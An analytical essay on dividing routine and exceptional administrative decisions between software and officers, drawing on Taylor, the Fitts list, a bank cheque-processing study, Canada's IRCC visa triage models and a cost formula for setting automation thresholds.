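# Dividing high-volume administrative decisions between machines and officers

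## What is being divided between machines and officers, and where did the idea come from?

High-volume administrative decisions are those that public agencies make about individual people and firms in very large numbers, applying the same rules to similar kinds of facts. Typical examples are decisions on visa applications, tax returns, customs declarations and benefit claims. Traditionally, an officer (a public employee with the legal authority to do so) decides each case. Many agencies now let software decide the predictable cases and give officers the rest.

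Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which explains when federal departments must follow Canada's rules on automated decisions, a decision is administrative if it could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes granting a permit and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. The rules do not bind every Canadian agency (the Canada Revenue Agency falls outside them), but the definition works well enough elsewhere.

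A routine case is one whose outcome follows predictably from recorded facts and earlier decisions. An exception is a case that the system does not settle and sends to an officer, and the exception rate is the share of all cases sent this way. A routine claim can still become an exception, for example if the software cannot read a smudged payslip. The system can also settle an unusual claim automatically if nobody recorded the fact that makes it unusual.

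### One application, from form to appeal

Suppose a tenant applies for a housing benefit. Most of the software described below comes from examples that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives to departments.

At intake, the tenant fills in a form and the agency opens a file. Software can hold the form back until every mandatory field is filled in, which is purely clerical work. It can also match the tenant's details against other records and show an officer the result. The Canadian rules apply to the matching but not to the field check, because a matched record contributes to the officer's decision.

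Triage comes next. Before any final decision, the agency sorts cases into groups that receive different handling. It might sort by province of residence, which takes no judgement, or use a model to sort by how complicated each claim seems. Triage doesn't refuse the tenant anything, but a claim in the slow pile waits longer and may be examined more closely. The Canadian rules cover triage when the machine has defined the criteria.

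Then an officer or a machine has to work out whether the tenant is eligible. Some conditions are plain, such as whether the tenant is over 18. Others need an assessment, such as whether two adults at one address live as a couple. Software can supply a fraud probability, a summary of the file, a score, or a recommendation to approve or deny. An officer has discretion where the law lets him or her choose between outcomes based on the individual case, and a recommendation on the screen bears directly on how he or she uses that discretion.

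The final decision can be fully automated, meaning that the system makes it alone, or partly automated. It is partly automated if software settled even one step in the process, or if an officer signed it after looking at a machine's score, so a decision attributed to an officer may still be partly automated.

If the claim is refused, the tenant can appeal. Canadian departments that automate decisions must offer recourse of this kind. An appeal also ends in an administrative decision, so software could in principle summarise the file or recommend an outcome. But the reviewing officer more urgently needs a record of the earlier stages. Without knowing that a triage score put the claim in the doubtful pile, the officer cannot tell whether the score was the problem.

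### Rules, models and errors

Software gets its criteria in one of two ways: people write them down, or the software derives them from past decisions.

Some written rules, such as a minimum age, come from the law, and others come from experienced officers. After ten years of handling claims, officers know which kinds almost never go wrong, and the agency can turn that knowledge into if-then statements, or officer rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counts a system built on officers' experience as one that replaces or assists judgement, but not a system that merely applies a clear age limit from a regulation. That seems right, even though both kinds of rule look equally mechanical on paper, because someone still had to judge which claims almost never go wrong, but did so earlier and once for everyone. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis call an agency that runs mainly in this way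 a system-level bureaucracy.

To build a learned model, data scientists give software a large set of past cases, each labelled with its recorded outcome, such as "refused" or "fraud confirmed". The software finds the combinations of facts that best predict the outcome, and the resulting sorting rules are model rules. Usually the model gives each new case a probability, and the agency sets a threshold, the level of predicted certainty above which a case is settled automatically. Whoever wrote an officer rule can be asked for reasons, whereas a model rule is based only on past decisions, including their mistakes. Many real systems combine the two kinds of rule, and the Canadian rules explicitly cover such combinations.

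Either kind of system can wrongly approve someone who does not qualify or wrongly refuse someone who does. The two errors harm different people, and wrong approvals are harder to detect. A wrongly refused tenant knows about the refusal and may appeal, while a wrongly approved one has an incentive to keep quiet. An agency that judges its software by counting successful appeals will therefore find some wrong refusals but almost no wrong approvals. The remedy is a quality sample, in which officers decide a random set of automatically settled cases again in full.

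Some agencies choose approve-only automation, in which software may grant claims but never refuse them. The software then cannot wrongly refuse anyone, though an officer still can, and wrong approvals remain. A third problem is the needless exception, a claim that the software could have approved correctly but sent to an officer. This is easy to forget because it isn't an error in the decision, but the tenant has to wait and the officer spends time confirming the obvious.

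### Taylor, Fitts and Simon

The idea of reserving people for unusual cases is older than the computer. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", called it the exception principle. His example in *Shop Management*, which was in print by 1911, is a manager swamped by letters and reports who feels obliged to initial every one. Taylor proposed that an assistant go through condensed, comparative reports on the whole business and point out departures from past averages or standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager could then spend more time on policy and on judging the people under him.

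Under Taylor's principle, the manager still sees a summary of everything, so he knows what is normal when an abnormal item reaches him. He also hears about unusually good results. An agency that sends its officers only the doubtful files has adopted only part of this principle.

Taylor was dividing work between a senior person and a junior one. The classic attempt to divide it between people and machines came in 1951, in an 84-page report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. The report contains eleven short statements, now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for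 long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. The machines of 1951 were better at responding quickly and with smooth force, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list is an instruction to automate whatever machines do better and leave people the rest. A benefits agency that followed it would give the software the arithmetic and repetition and keep officers for patterns, induction and judgement. Fitts and his co-authors observed that nobody had managed to build a machine that reasons inductively, but a learned model now does this when it extracts sorting rules from old files. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, accept that machine learning has changed this entry. The reason for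 an officer to see a case at all must then rest mainly on "judgement", the vaguest of the eleven entries.

The 1951 report was more careful than the list alone suggests. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and it described four possible arrangements: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with machine help in handling data. All four have rough counterparts in a modern agency. The third is closest to sending exceptions to officers, and the fourth corresponds to an officer deciding every case with a score on the screen.

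Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early artificial intelligence, separated programmed decisions from nonprogrammed ones in *The new science of management decision* (1960). Management textbooks still teach the distinction. O'Reilly's *How Does a Manager Make Programmed Decisions?*, a textbook extract, describes decisions as programmed "to the extent that" they are repetitive and somebody has worked out a specific way of handling them. Nonprogrammed decisions are novel and need thought.

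"To the extent that" makes this a matter of degree. It also sets two conditions, and a decision can meet one without the other. Volume alone does not make a decision programmable, since immigration officers may ask thousands of times a year whether a marriage is genuine without anyone having worked out a dependable procedure for answering. A difficult decision can still be programmable. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* notes that a programmed decision may be fairly complex, and a tax calculation is a good example.

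Decisions can also move from one category to the other once somebody finds a procedure. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, argued that as people solve the technical problems of programming an activity, the choice between human and computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other effects of the change.

### Two floors of a bank

The best detailed account of what happens when a machine takes the routine cases is about cheques. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied one of the twenty largest banks in the United States, which they call Cabot Bank. Over fifteen months from April 1998, they conducted 25 interviews with workers and managers, watched each of two departments for about ten hours, and collected the bank's records on staffing and pay.

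The downstairs department processed 2.8 million cheques a day. About 3 per cent went upstairs for individual attention: overdrafts, cheques that a customer wanted to stop, closed accounts, suspected frauds, and cheques large enough to require a signature check. Before the change, a downstairs "proof machine operator" did everything to a bundle of cheques, from pulling out the staples and typing in the amounts to looking for the mistake if the total was wrong. Upstairs, one clerk compared signatures, another handled stop orders and another overdrafts, and a cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached anyone with authority to decide. One manager recalled that people "checked their brains at the door," and staff turnover ran at 30 per cent a year.

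In 1994 the bank began photographing every cheque and using software to read the amounts from the images. By 1999 the software could read about 57 per cent of them. The other 43 per cent went to a fast typist who looked only at the figures. If that failed, they went to a slower typist who could see the whole cheque and compare the figures with the words. The bank therefore had two streams of exceptions. Staff downstairs handled cheques that the machine could not read, and staff upstairs handled cheques that raised a question about whether the bank should pay, even if they were legible. An agency's exceptions are a similar mixture, and an officer deciphering smudged payslips exercises little discretion.

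The reading software sometimes misread an amount and sometimes rejected a cheque as illegible after reading it correctly. Misreadings cost more because staff had to correct them later. The bank tuned the software to minimise the total cost of processing. In effect, it knowingly set a threshold that balanced bad automatic decisions against needless exceptions, based on cost.

Jobs on the two floors then changed in opposite ways. Downstairs, managers used the equipment vendor's standard template to split the operator's job into narrower ones: preparing cheques, typing amounts and balancing deposits. Autor and colleagues suspect that the old job had been broad mainly because passing paper between workers was expensive. That reason disappeared once any clerk could call up any image. The number of workers the department needed per million cheques fell from 67 to 53, according to the Boston Fed's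 *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the researchers' version for general readers.

Upstairs, managers asked the clerks what annoyed them. The clerks wanted to divide the work by customer account instead of by type of exception. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then try to stop them, and each cheque could trigger an overdraft exception, a stop-payment exception and a signature check. Three clerks would then look for the same paper cheque, each knowing only part of the case, and the customer might be charged two fees, one of them by mistake. Under the new plan, one clerk handled all the exceptions on an account, after 80 hours of training.

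The department had needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. After the reorganisation, while it still worked on paper, it needed 530, and imaging reduced that to 470. Two-thirds of the saving therefore came from changing who did what, and a third from the technology. Average pay in the department rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in constant dollars, and the bank began recruiting college graduates because managers found computer skills easier to teach than the ability to "see the whole picture".

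The two floors differed partly because of the tasks themselves. The downstairs tasks came in a fixed sequence and needed different skills, so they were easy to separate. The upstairs tasks depended on one another, and customer service mattered more there. But the vice-president in charge also wanted more interesting jobs, and some other banks that bought the same technology kept their exception clerks specialised. The technology therefore determined which tasks were automated, but not how the remaining work was organised.

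This evidence comes from a single bank, its managers supplied the productivity figures, and cheque clerks do not decide whether someone has the right to enter a country. Still, the staffing numbers suggest that an agency that automates 97 per cent of its files would need more than 3 per cent of its officers to handle the rest. In 1998 the downstairs department had 148 workers for its 2.8 million cheques, while 470 workers handled 65,000 exceptions. The exceptions were at most about 3 per cent of the cheques, but they occupied about three-quarters of the staff on the two floors.

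Autor and colleagues explained the split by what people can write down as if-then instructions, and noted that a program typically gets stuck when it meets something its programmer did not anticipate. They treated this as a limitation, which it is, but it is also a safeguard, because a program that gets stuck produces an exception. The study is dated in this respect, since a learned model will usually return a score for any file with the right fields filled in, including a novel case (one unlike those used to train the model).

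### Can work be handed over piece by piece?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption behind everything so far, that one can automate the parts of a job a machine does well and leave the rest unchanged. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a later nickname for the Fitts list.) They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A tally of who does what misses these effects. They also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody planned. They think designers should ask how people and machines can get along together.

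An officer who used to see ninety ordinary claims and ten unusual ones a week, and now sees a hundred unusual ones, has the same post and legal powers, but it is hard to maintain that the job is the same. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. A later critique, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), argues that measuring people against machines led engineers to try to make people perform more reliably, like the machines.

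De Winter and Dodou defend the list because they think a theory should be simple and that the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that functions go to the machine once it outperforms the person. They complain that talk of teamwork and complementarity is hard to test and doesn't tell a designer explicitly whether to automate a given function. They cite another researcher, Lintern, for the view that nobody who stops asking that question can expect engineers to listen. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. It cautioned against assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it fails, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill.

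The complaint about explicit answers is a strong one, at least for agencies, because they have to route every application and can't do that with advice to "get along together". But the defence concedes a good deal. De Winter and Dodou regard the list as a theory that explains allocations people have already made, and say that on this reading its aim is not to guide engineering decisions. An agency choosing a threshold wants that guidance. De Winter and Dodou also report that Fitts himself later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

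The bank case partly supports both views. Managers divided the work task by task, and this saved labour on both floors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such allocation cannot help. Yet the job that remained upstairs needed different training, different recruits and higher pay, much as Dekker and Woods would expect. The reasonable course is to ask which tasks should go to machines and which to officers, and then to treat the officer's job as a new one each time the answer changes.

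The question is also hard to answer in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that methods for allocating functions depend on large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to the design in question, and that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will." Price was writing about the design of human-machine systems in general. Agencies are better placed than most designers because they hold very large numbers of decided cases, but those files show what officers decided and only sometimes whether they were right.

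## How does a working system sort the cases? Canada's visitor visas

Since 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has sorted applications with rules learned from its own past decisions. It began with visitor visas. Singh (2026), in *Canada Visitor Visa Approvals Jump In 2026, But Not For Everyone*, counts 816,745 visitor visa approvals in the first eight months of 2026. Across all its programmes, the department has used automated tools on more than seven million applications since 2013, according to The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing* (2026).

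An applicant for a visitor visa has to pass two tests. Eligibility covers the requirements of the visa itself, above all whether the visitor will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers security, crime, health, finances and misrepresentation. IRCC lets software approve eligibility for some applicants, but an officer always checks admissibility and makes the final decision.

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, pieced together much of the procedure from published documents and interviews with immigration officials. Of the 198 people approached, 89 per cent declined to be interviewed, so this account of the early system relies on few interviewees.

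### From officer rules to final decision

The system first applies officer rules, which flag features that make a refusal more likely, such as a criminal record, or that call for another document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Any application with such a feature goes to an officer for ordinary processing. IRCC's Beijing office wrote the rules for the Chinese applications using statistics, industry trends and past cases, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of released government documents. At this stage the rules can only remove an application from the automatic route, not approve it.

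The remaining applications go through a decision tree, which is a series of either-or questions about the applicant. In a made-up example, the first question might be whether the applicant has visited Canada before, and the next, for those who have, whether they left on time. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, and each application reaches exactly one leaf.

To build the tree, analysts choose which recorded facts are reliable enough to use. A commercial statistics package then tests millions of combinations of those facts against past decisions, and each path to a leaf becomes a model rule. If officers approved nearly everyone who matched a rule, IRCC can treat new applicants who match it as routine.

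The system then puts each application into one of three tiers. Tier 1 contains the simplest applications, and the software approves their eligibility without an officer looking at it. The rules are secret, but IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives one example of a routine case: certain people whom the department had approved to visit in the past ten years. Tiers 2 and 3 contain applications of medium and high complexity, and officers decide both eligibility and admissibility for these.

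An officer must still check admissibility for a Tier 1 application and issue or refuse the visa. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the officer can overturn the automatic eligibility approval at this point. This probably happens rarely. Nalbandian found that the department told officers not to revisit eligibility unless they found something relevant in the admissibility check or the passport.

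Someone must still be accountable for the approvals that no officer examined. Visa officers reviewed each rule that could put an application in Tier 1, and a Director General then formally approved the rules. That official became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issues.

### The 2018 pilot

IRCC started with online applications from China in April 2018 and added India in August. In *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, Laferrière and McPherson (2019) reported that about 62 per cent of the Chinese applications went through the model, while the officer rules sent the other 38 per cent straight to officers. Of all the Chinese applications, 40 per cent fell in the low-complexity tier, 11 per cent in the medium and 12 per cent in the high (the figures are rounded).

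The software therefore approved eligibility for two applicants in five. The exception rate on eligibility was about 60 per cent, roughly twenty times the rate at the American bank whose cheques Autor and colleagues studied. Most of the exceptions came from the rules officers had written, not the learned model, so an agency that wanted fewer exceptions would have to look first at those rules.

Before the pilot, a low-risk file took 6 minutes 48 seconds to handle. Afterwards, a Tier 1 file took 52 seconds, 87 per cent less. Average times ranged from 6 minutes 13 seconds to 9 minutes 19 seconds for high-risk files before the pilot and for files in the three streams that officers still reviewed in full.

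By a rough estimate, the forty Tier 1 applications in every hundred saved officers about four hours. If the other sixty took as long as before, total handling time fell by roughly a third, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining time went on those sixty. The total saving is substantial but much smaller than 87 per cent, because that figure applies only to the Tier 1 files, which were already among the quickest.

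The department was reporting on its own pilot, and the 52 seconds is only the time an officer spent handling a file, so the applicant may still have waited months. IRCC reported spending about $15 million on advanced analytics over the five years to 2021–22, mostly on salaries, hardware and software.

Speed also doesn't measure whether the approvals were right, so IRCC checked them with a quality sample. Each day it gave 10 per cent of Tier 1 applications to officers for a full decision without telling them that the model had already approved eligibility. IRCC had to hide this because officers who knew might have gone along with the model. Nalbandian reports that officers reached the same decision as the model in 99 per cent of these cases from the launch to 19 February 2020.

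The 99 per cent figure is still easy to overrate. Officers would almost always approve people in Tier 1 anyway, so high agreement is expected. The sample also covers only approvals, so it cannot show how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 the software could safely have approved. It measures agreement with officers, who may themselves misjudge who will go home. IRCC also monitored visitors' conduct after they arrived, which comes closer to testing whether an approval was right but provides no information about people whom officers refused.

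### Why a tree, and why the secrecy?

IRCC has published two documents about the design. One is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire in which a department scores the risks of its own system, and the other is a peer review by the National Research Council. The Council did its review in 2018, before the federal directive on automated decisions existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public record for both documents, warns that the review does not cover everything in the directive. Nalbandian adds that the Council is a government body, so the government was in effect assessing itself.

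*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed both documents. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many trees. IRCC kept the single tree because people could explain it. With a tree, a reviewer can read the exact path that led to an approval and object to one step in it. IRCC seems to have sacrificed little performance, since someone who worked on the pilot told Nalbandian that an opaque model had not performed much better.

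The training data posed a different problem, because refusals were fairly rare. If officers approved nine applicants in ten, a model that approved everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time but useless for sorting. The analysts used under-sampling, leaving some approved files out of the training set so that refusals made up a larger share of it and the model had to learn what distinguishes the two groups. Because approvals are scarcer in this set than in real life, analysts need to test the rules on files with the ordinary mix before trusting the rules' percentages.

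Refusals are no longer rare. Singh (2025), in *Canada rejected 2.3 million visas in 2024; study permit refusals hit 52%*, reports that Canada refused 35 per cent of temporary resident applications in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2024. Those figures include students and workers, so they do not give the rate for visitors alone. Even so, Nalbandian says IRCC drew its training files from 2015 to 2017, when decisions were more generous. A model built on those files would poorly predict officers' decisions now unless the department kept it up to date.

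The Council endorsed retraining every three months, which means fitting the tree again to more recent decisions. Retraining does not settle who checks the new rules. In 2019 Laferrière and McPherson described a machine that was "automatically adjusting the factors" as data came in on visitors who had broken their conditions. IRCC now says that people control every update and that the system does not create or use new rules on its own.

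According to the impact assessment, officers do not know the rules for triage or automatic approval and do not receive the system's analysis of a file. The department withholds this information to prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Keeping the rules confidential also makes it harder for applicants to tailor their forms to them.

The blinding is incomplete, though. An officer who handles a Tier 1 file has to know that eligibility is already settled, or the system would save no time. Unless the file belongs to the quality sample, an officer who has to decide eligibility can infer that the software did not approve it, but doesn't know why.

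Data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry saw the danger in a later model for work permits under International Experience Canada, a youth exchange programme. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, they warned that officers might check admissibility less strictly if they knew the software had approved eligibility. IRCC answered that it had left the rules out of the user manual and would have staff fully reassess a random sample twice a week. It expected these steps also to help with the opposite risk, that officers would refuse more of the files the software had not approved. IRCC (2023) went further for a set of tools that use only officer rules, telling officers that the triage groups offer "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level".

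Secrecy also makes bad rules harder to correct, because officers who cannot see a rule cannot report that it is bad, even if they see its results every day. IRCC partly makes up for this by having experienced officers review the rules before launch, but most of the people who handle the files afterwards can correct the model only through their decisions.

A 56-page internal "playbook" from February 2021 sets out the department's thinking about which work to automate. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Immigration department's internal 'playbook' reveals vision for use of AI*, obtained a copy through an access-to-information request. Before automating a task, staff should ask, "Is this a situation in which reasonable minds may differ?" If so, the playbook advises against automation. It also says that officers should be "informed, not led to conclusions". Under its guidance, an opaque algorithm may help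 decide where to put an office but must not be the sole basis for deciding who may immigrate.

IRCC's design makes sense only if the "reasonable minds" test applies to individual cases and not to the whole type of decision. Applied to the whole type, the test would rule out the visitor-visa system, since reasonable officers can easily disagree about whether a stranger will go home. Two officers may disagree about a first-time traveller with modest savings, but they are unlikely to disagree about someone who has visited twice and left on time. The blind quality sample then directly checks whether the test is met, because it measures how often an officer disagrees with the model about a Tier 1 applicant.

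The playbook is less convincing when it recommends against letting applicants opt out of automation in favour of human review. It argues that opting out would reduce speed and consistency and wrongly imply that automation is inferior. Under approve-only automation, few people would have a reason to opt out of an automatic approval. The applicants with something to complain about are in the slower groups, and they already get a human review.

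### From two countries to most of the department

In January 2022, IRCC announced that it was extending the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). It updated the Chinese and Indian models and built a third for all other countries. By then it had started using similar software in other programmes. The main systems appear below, based on IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a ministerial briefing note from February 2026, and IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The date for travel authorisations comes from Meurrens Law.

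| Type of application | Start | Source of the rules | What software may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorisations, for visitors who need no visa | 2015 | Officers | The whole application, in some cases |
| Visitor visas, China and India | 2018 | Officers and model | Eligibility |
| Spouses and partners already in Canada | 2021 | Officers and model | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant |
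| Visitor visas, all other countries | January 2022 | Officers and model | Eligibility |
| Visitor records, for people extending a stay | October 2022 | Officers and model | Eligibility |
| International Experience Canada work permits | November 2023 | Officers | Eligibility |
| Spouses and partners overseas | May 2024 | Officers and model | Eligibility |

The department usually gives an assurance that an officer makes the final decision, but the first row is an exception. For some travel authorisations, software based on officers' rules approves eligibility and admissibility and closes the case. IRCC did the same for some emergency travel applications from Ukraine. A narrower assurance, that no tool refuses an application or recommends a refusal, holds across the department.

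Newer models keep appearing. The Open Government Portal lists an assessment, released in November 2025, of one that handles eligibility for study permit extensions.

The work-permit model has the fullest published results. In its *Gender-Based Analysis Plus*, an assessment of the model's effects on different groups, IRCC ran the model on two past seasons with known outcomes. The model put 46 per cent of the 2019 applications and 48 per cent of those from 2022 in Tier 1. Officers had approved all 37,197 of the Tier 1 cases from 2019 and all but five of the 34,232 from 2022. On open applications from the 2023 season, the model put only 33 per cent in Tier 1.

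Officers had also approved 81 per cent of the Tier 2 cases in 2019 and 87 per cent in 2022, which IRCC took as a sign that a future version could move more cases into Tier 1. Some of these cases probably did not need an officer, but the approval rate alone cannot show how many. Every applicant from South Korea and Taiwan went to Tier 2 because of a compulsory medical examination, and every Italian applicant did because of a residency certificate. An officer had to act on those files even if nobody doubted the outcome.

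In *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), the Auditor General found that IRCC had not monitored whether its model for spouses in Canada was shortening processing times for all applicants, as intended, or affecting some groups differently. The Auditor General told the House of Commons that people whom the model passed received faster decisions, while others continued to wait a long time.

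IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) answers that the tool does not put any application on hold or move routine ones up the queue. It argues that officers reach the other files sooner because they spend less time on routine ones. The department promised to monitor the difference in processing times and to prepare a plan if extra resources could reduce it. The argument is a plausible prediction about waiting times, but the Auditor General's complaint was that the department had not checked it. By the end of October 2023, officers had finished more than 63,500 applications that the model had triaged.

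These models all identify people to approve, whereas the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, searches for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone tried to misuse a programme, for example with a forged document. The department uses those patterns to pick out new applications that may need further verification. Specialised risk assessment units work with the tool, and IRCC does not pass the tool's output directly to the officer who decides the case, so that nobody refuses an application merely because the tool flagged it.

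This second step is a sensible precaution, though an applicant picked for verification may still face delay and closer questioning. The tool learns only from fraud that officers have found, so if they have mostly looked for forged bank statements from one region, it will be good at finding more of those but may miss a new kind of forgery from elsewhere.

The February 2026 note describes the models and gives their dates, but it does not give the current share of visitors who receive automatic eligibility approval or the rate at which officers agree. The 2022 briefing stated only that "a certain percentage" of the approvals go to officers for full review. The best accuracy figures for visitor visas are therefore more than six years old and come from the models for China and India, not the third model, which covers every other country.

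According to the note, IRCC uses no "intelligent automation", which relies on AI for learning and decision-making, as distinct from routine automation based on rules that people set. This is puzzling, because some of the department's visitor-visa rules come from machine learning and are used to approve eligibility. The department could reply that people review these rules and that the software does not change them in use. That describes the safeguards fairly, but officers still did not write the rules that came from machine learning.

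### What applicants see, and the dispute over Chinook

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with what applicants say on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by theme, and closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas. One applicant reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada, but an officer refused the visa for insufficient funds. In another post, a pregnant woman whose parents had been refused wondered whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year.

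The researchers describe three gaps between the government's view of the system and applicants' experience of it. Officials can inspect the tree and its records, but applicants have to guess from other people's results how much money is enough. Applicants also suspect that nationality and previous visas affect their treatment, although the department presents one uniform procedure. Finally, the impact assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", yet applicants plan weddings, jobs and births around the wait.

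Only about 5 per cent of the posts collected, roughly 160, concerned visitor visas, and people whose visas arrived promptly have little reason to write. The posts also cannot show that triage caused any particular refusal or delay, and applicants presumably struggled to guess officers' reasons long before 2018. The study does show that publishing an impact assessment has not helped these people understand their own cases. It also rightly points out that automatic approval speeds up the cases that were already easy and does little for the applicants who face the most uncertainty.

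Nationality deserves more attention than the assessment gives it. Das and colleagues found that the assessment covers bias testing by gender but does not substantially address nationality or wealth. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that software trained on discriminatory human decisions would repeat the discrimination. A model that can only approve applications could still discriminate in this way. If officers had been too hard on applicants from one country, fewer applicants from that country would fit a path to Tier 1, and the rest would wait for an officer.

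In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, IRCC responds that it trains officers to assess applications consistently whatever the country of origin, and that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and work under human oversight. It points to its published assessments and its public register of AI systems, and notes that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told the outlet that this response doesn't address the triage itself. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the group the system put them in, and the records they can obtain include no simple note of whether automated triage was involved.

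Many lawyers' complaints concern a different program, Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel. It extracts information from many applications and shows it to an officer in one spreadsheet. According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law summarises, officers can complete administrative steps in batches, set "risk indicators" and word flags, and generate standard refusal notes. When officers open the program, they see a reminder that it does not replace reading the documents and that they should write an individual note if the standard one does not fit.

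Chinook contains no AI, and IRCC has repeatedly corrected reports that it does. That only partly answers the complaint that officers spend too little time on each file and give reasons that could apply to anyone, because a spreadsheet can encourage this as easily as a learned model can. In Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026), the lawyer Nalini Reddy described a client whom an officer refused because her family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. Her partner was Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family were in the Philippines. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, won a court review for an Afghan client, who then received a second refusal that copied the reasons of the first.

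Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers seem to spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, based on internal figures. The average across all files in the 2018 pilot works out to at least four minutes. The two figures cover different mixes of applications, but if hers is right, officers are now much faster than they were even in the pilot.

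Lawyers also cite the rise in Federal Court immigration cases, from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. The minister's press secretary denied that automation was driving the increase, citing record numbers of applications and decisions, as well as limits on admissions. One of the critics, Jacqueline Bonisteel, agreed that growing demand and tighter limits could explain part of it. The court figures do not show whether automation is responsible, because refusals also rose sharply in the same period and any refusal can lead to a lawsuit. Individual files are better evidence of careless decisions, but lawyers select the bad ones, so the files do not show how common such decisions are.

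IRCC has since started sending the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter, under a policy described in its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Applicants can therefore see whether the officer discussed the evidence or used a stock phrase without having to request the file.

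## How is the line between automatic and officer decisions calculated?

An agency that automates its routine cases has to decide how certain the software must be before it settles one. The standard method comes from machines that read characters. Chow (1957) put a weight on each type of error, each correct reading and each rejection, where the machine leaves a character unread. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the best rule for rejecting. Researchers call withholding a decision in this way the reject option. In an agency, a rejected case is an exception and goes to an officer.

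### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

Suppose an error costs 600, a review costs 30, and officers never make mistakes. An automatic decision then costs, on average, 600 times the chance that the machine is wrong. This exceeds 30 once the chance of error passes 5 per cent, so the agency should set its threshold at 95 per cent certainty.

This works only if a review costs less than half as much as an error. A machine that picks the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so if reviews cost more than that, letting the machine decide always costs less on average. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) makes the same point about setting the cost of rejection (leaving a case undecided by the machine) too high.

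Officers do make mistakes, of course. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore count the expert's errors as well as the machine's, and allow for an extra charge each time the system consults the expert. For a group of similar cases, let *m* be the machine's error rate, *o* the officers' error rate, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. An automatic decision costs *m* × *E* on average. An officer's decision costs *R* + *o* × *E*, because the agency pays for the review and then for any mistakes the officer makes. It should automate when

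*m* × *E* < *R* + *o* × *E*,

which rearranges to

(*m* − *o*) × *E* < *R*.

The left side is the value of the officer's extra accuracy, and the right side is its price. Here are three invented groups of cases, again with a review cost of 30:

| Group | Machine error | Officer error | Value of officer's extra accuracy if an error costs 600 | Value if an error costs 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
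| B | 4% | 2% | 12 | 36 |
| C | 20% | 8% | 72 | 216 |

With an error cost of 600, the agency automates groups A and B and sends C to officers. At 1,800, it sends B to officers too, although neither the software nor the officers have changed. The switch for B happens at 1,500. Whoever sets the cost of an error therefore largely sets the exception rate. A data scientist cannot find that cost in the files, because it depends on judgments such as how bad it is to refuse a grandmother a visit to her family. Ministers and senior officials ought to make those judgments openly.

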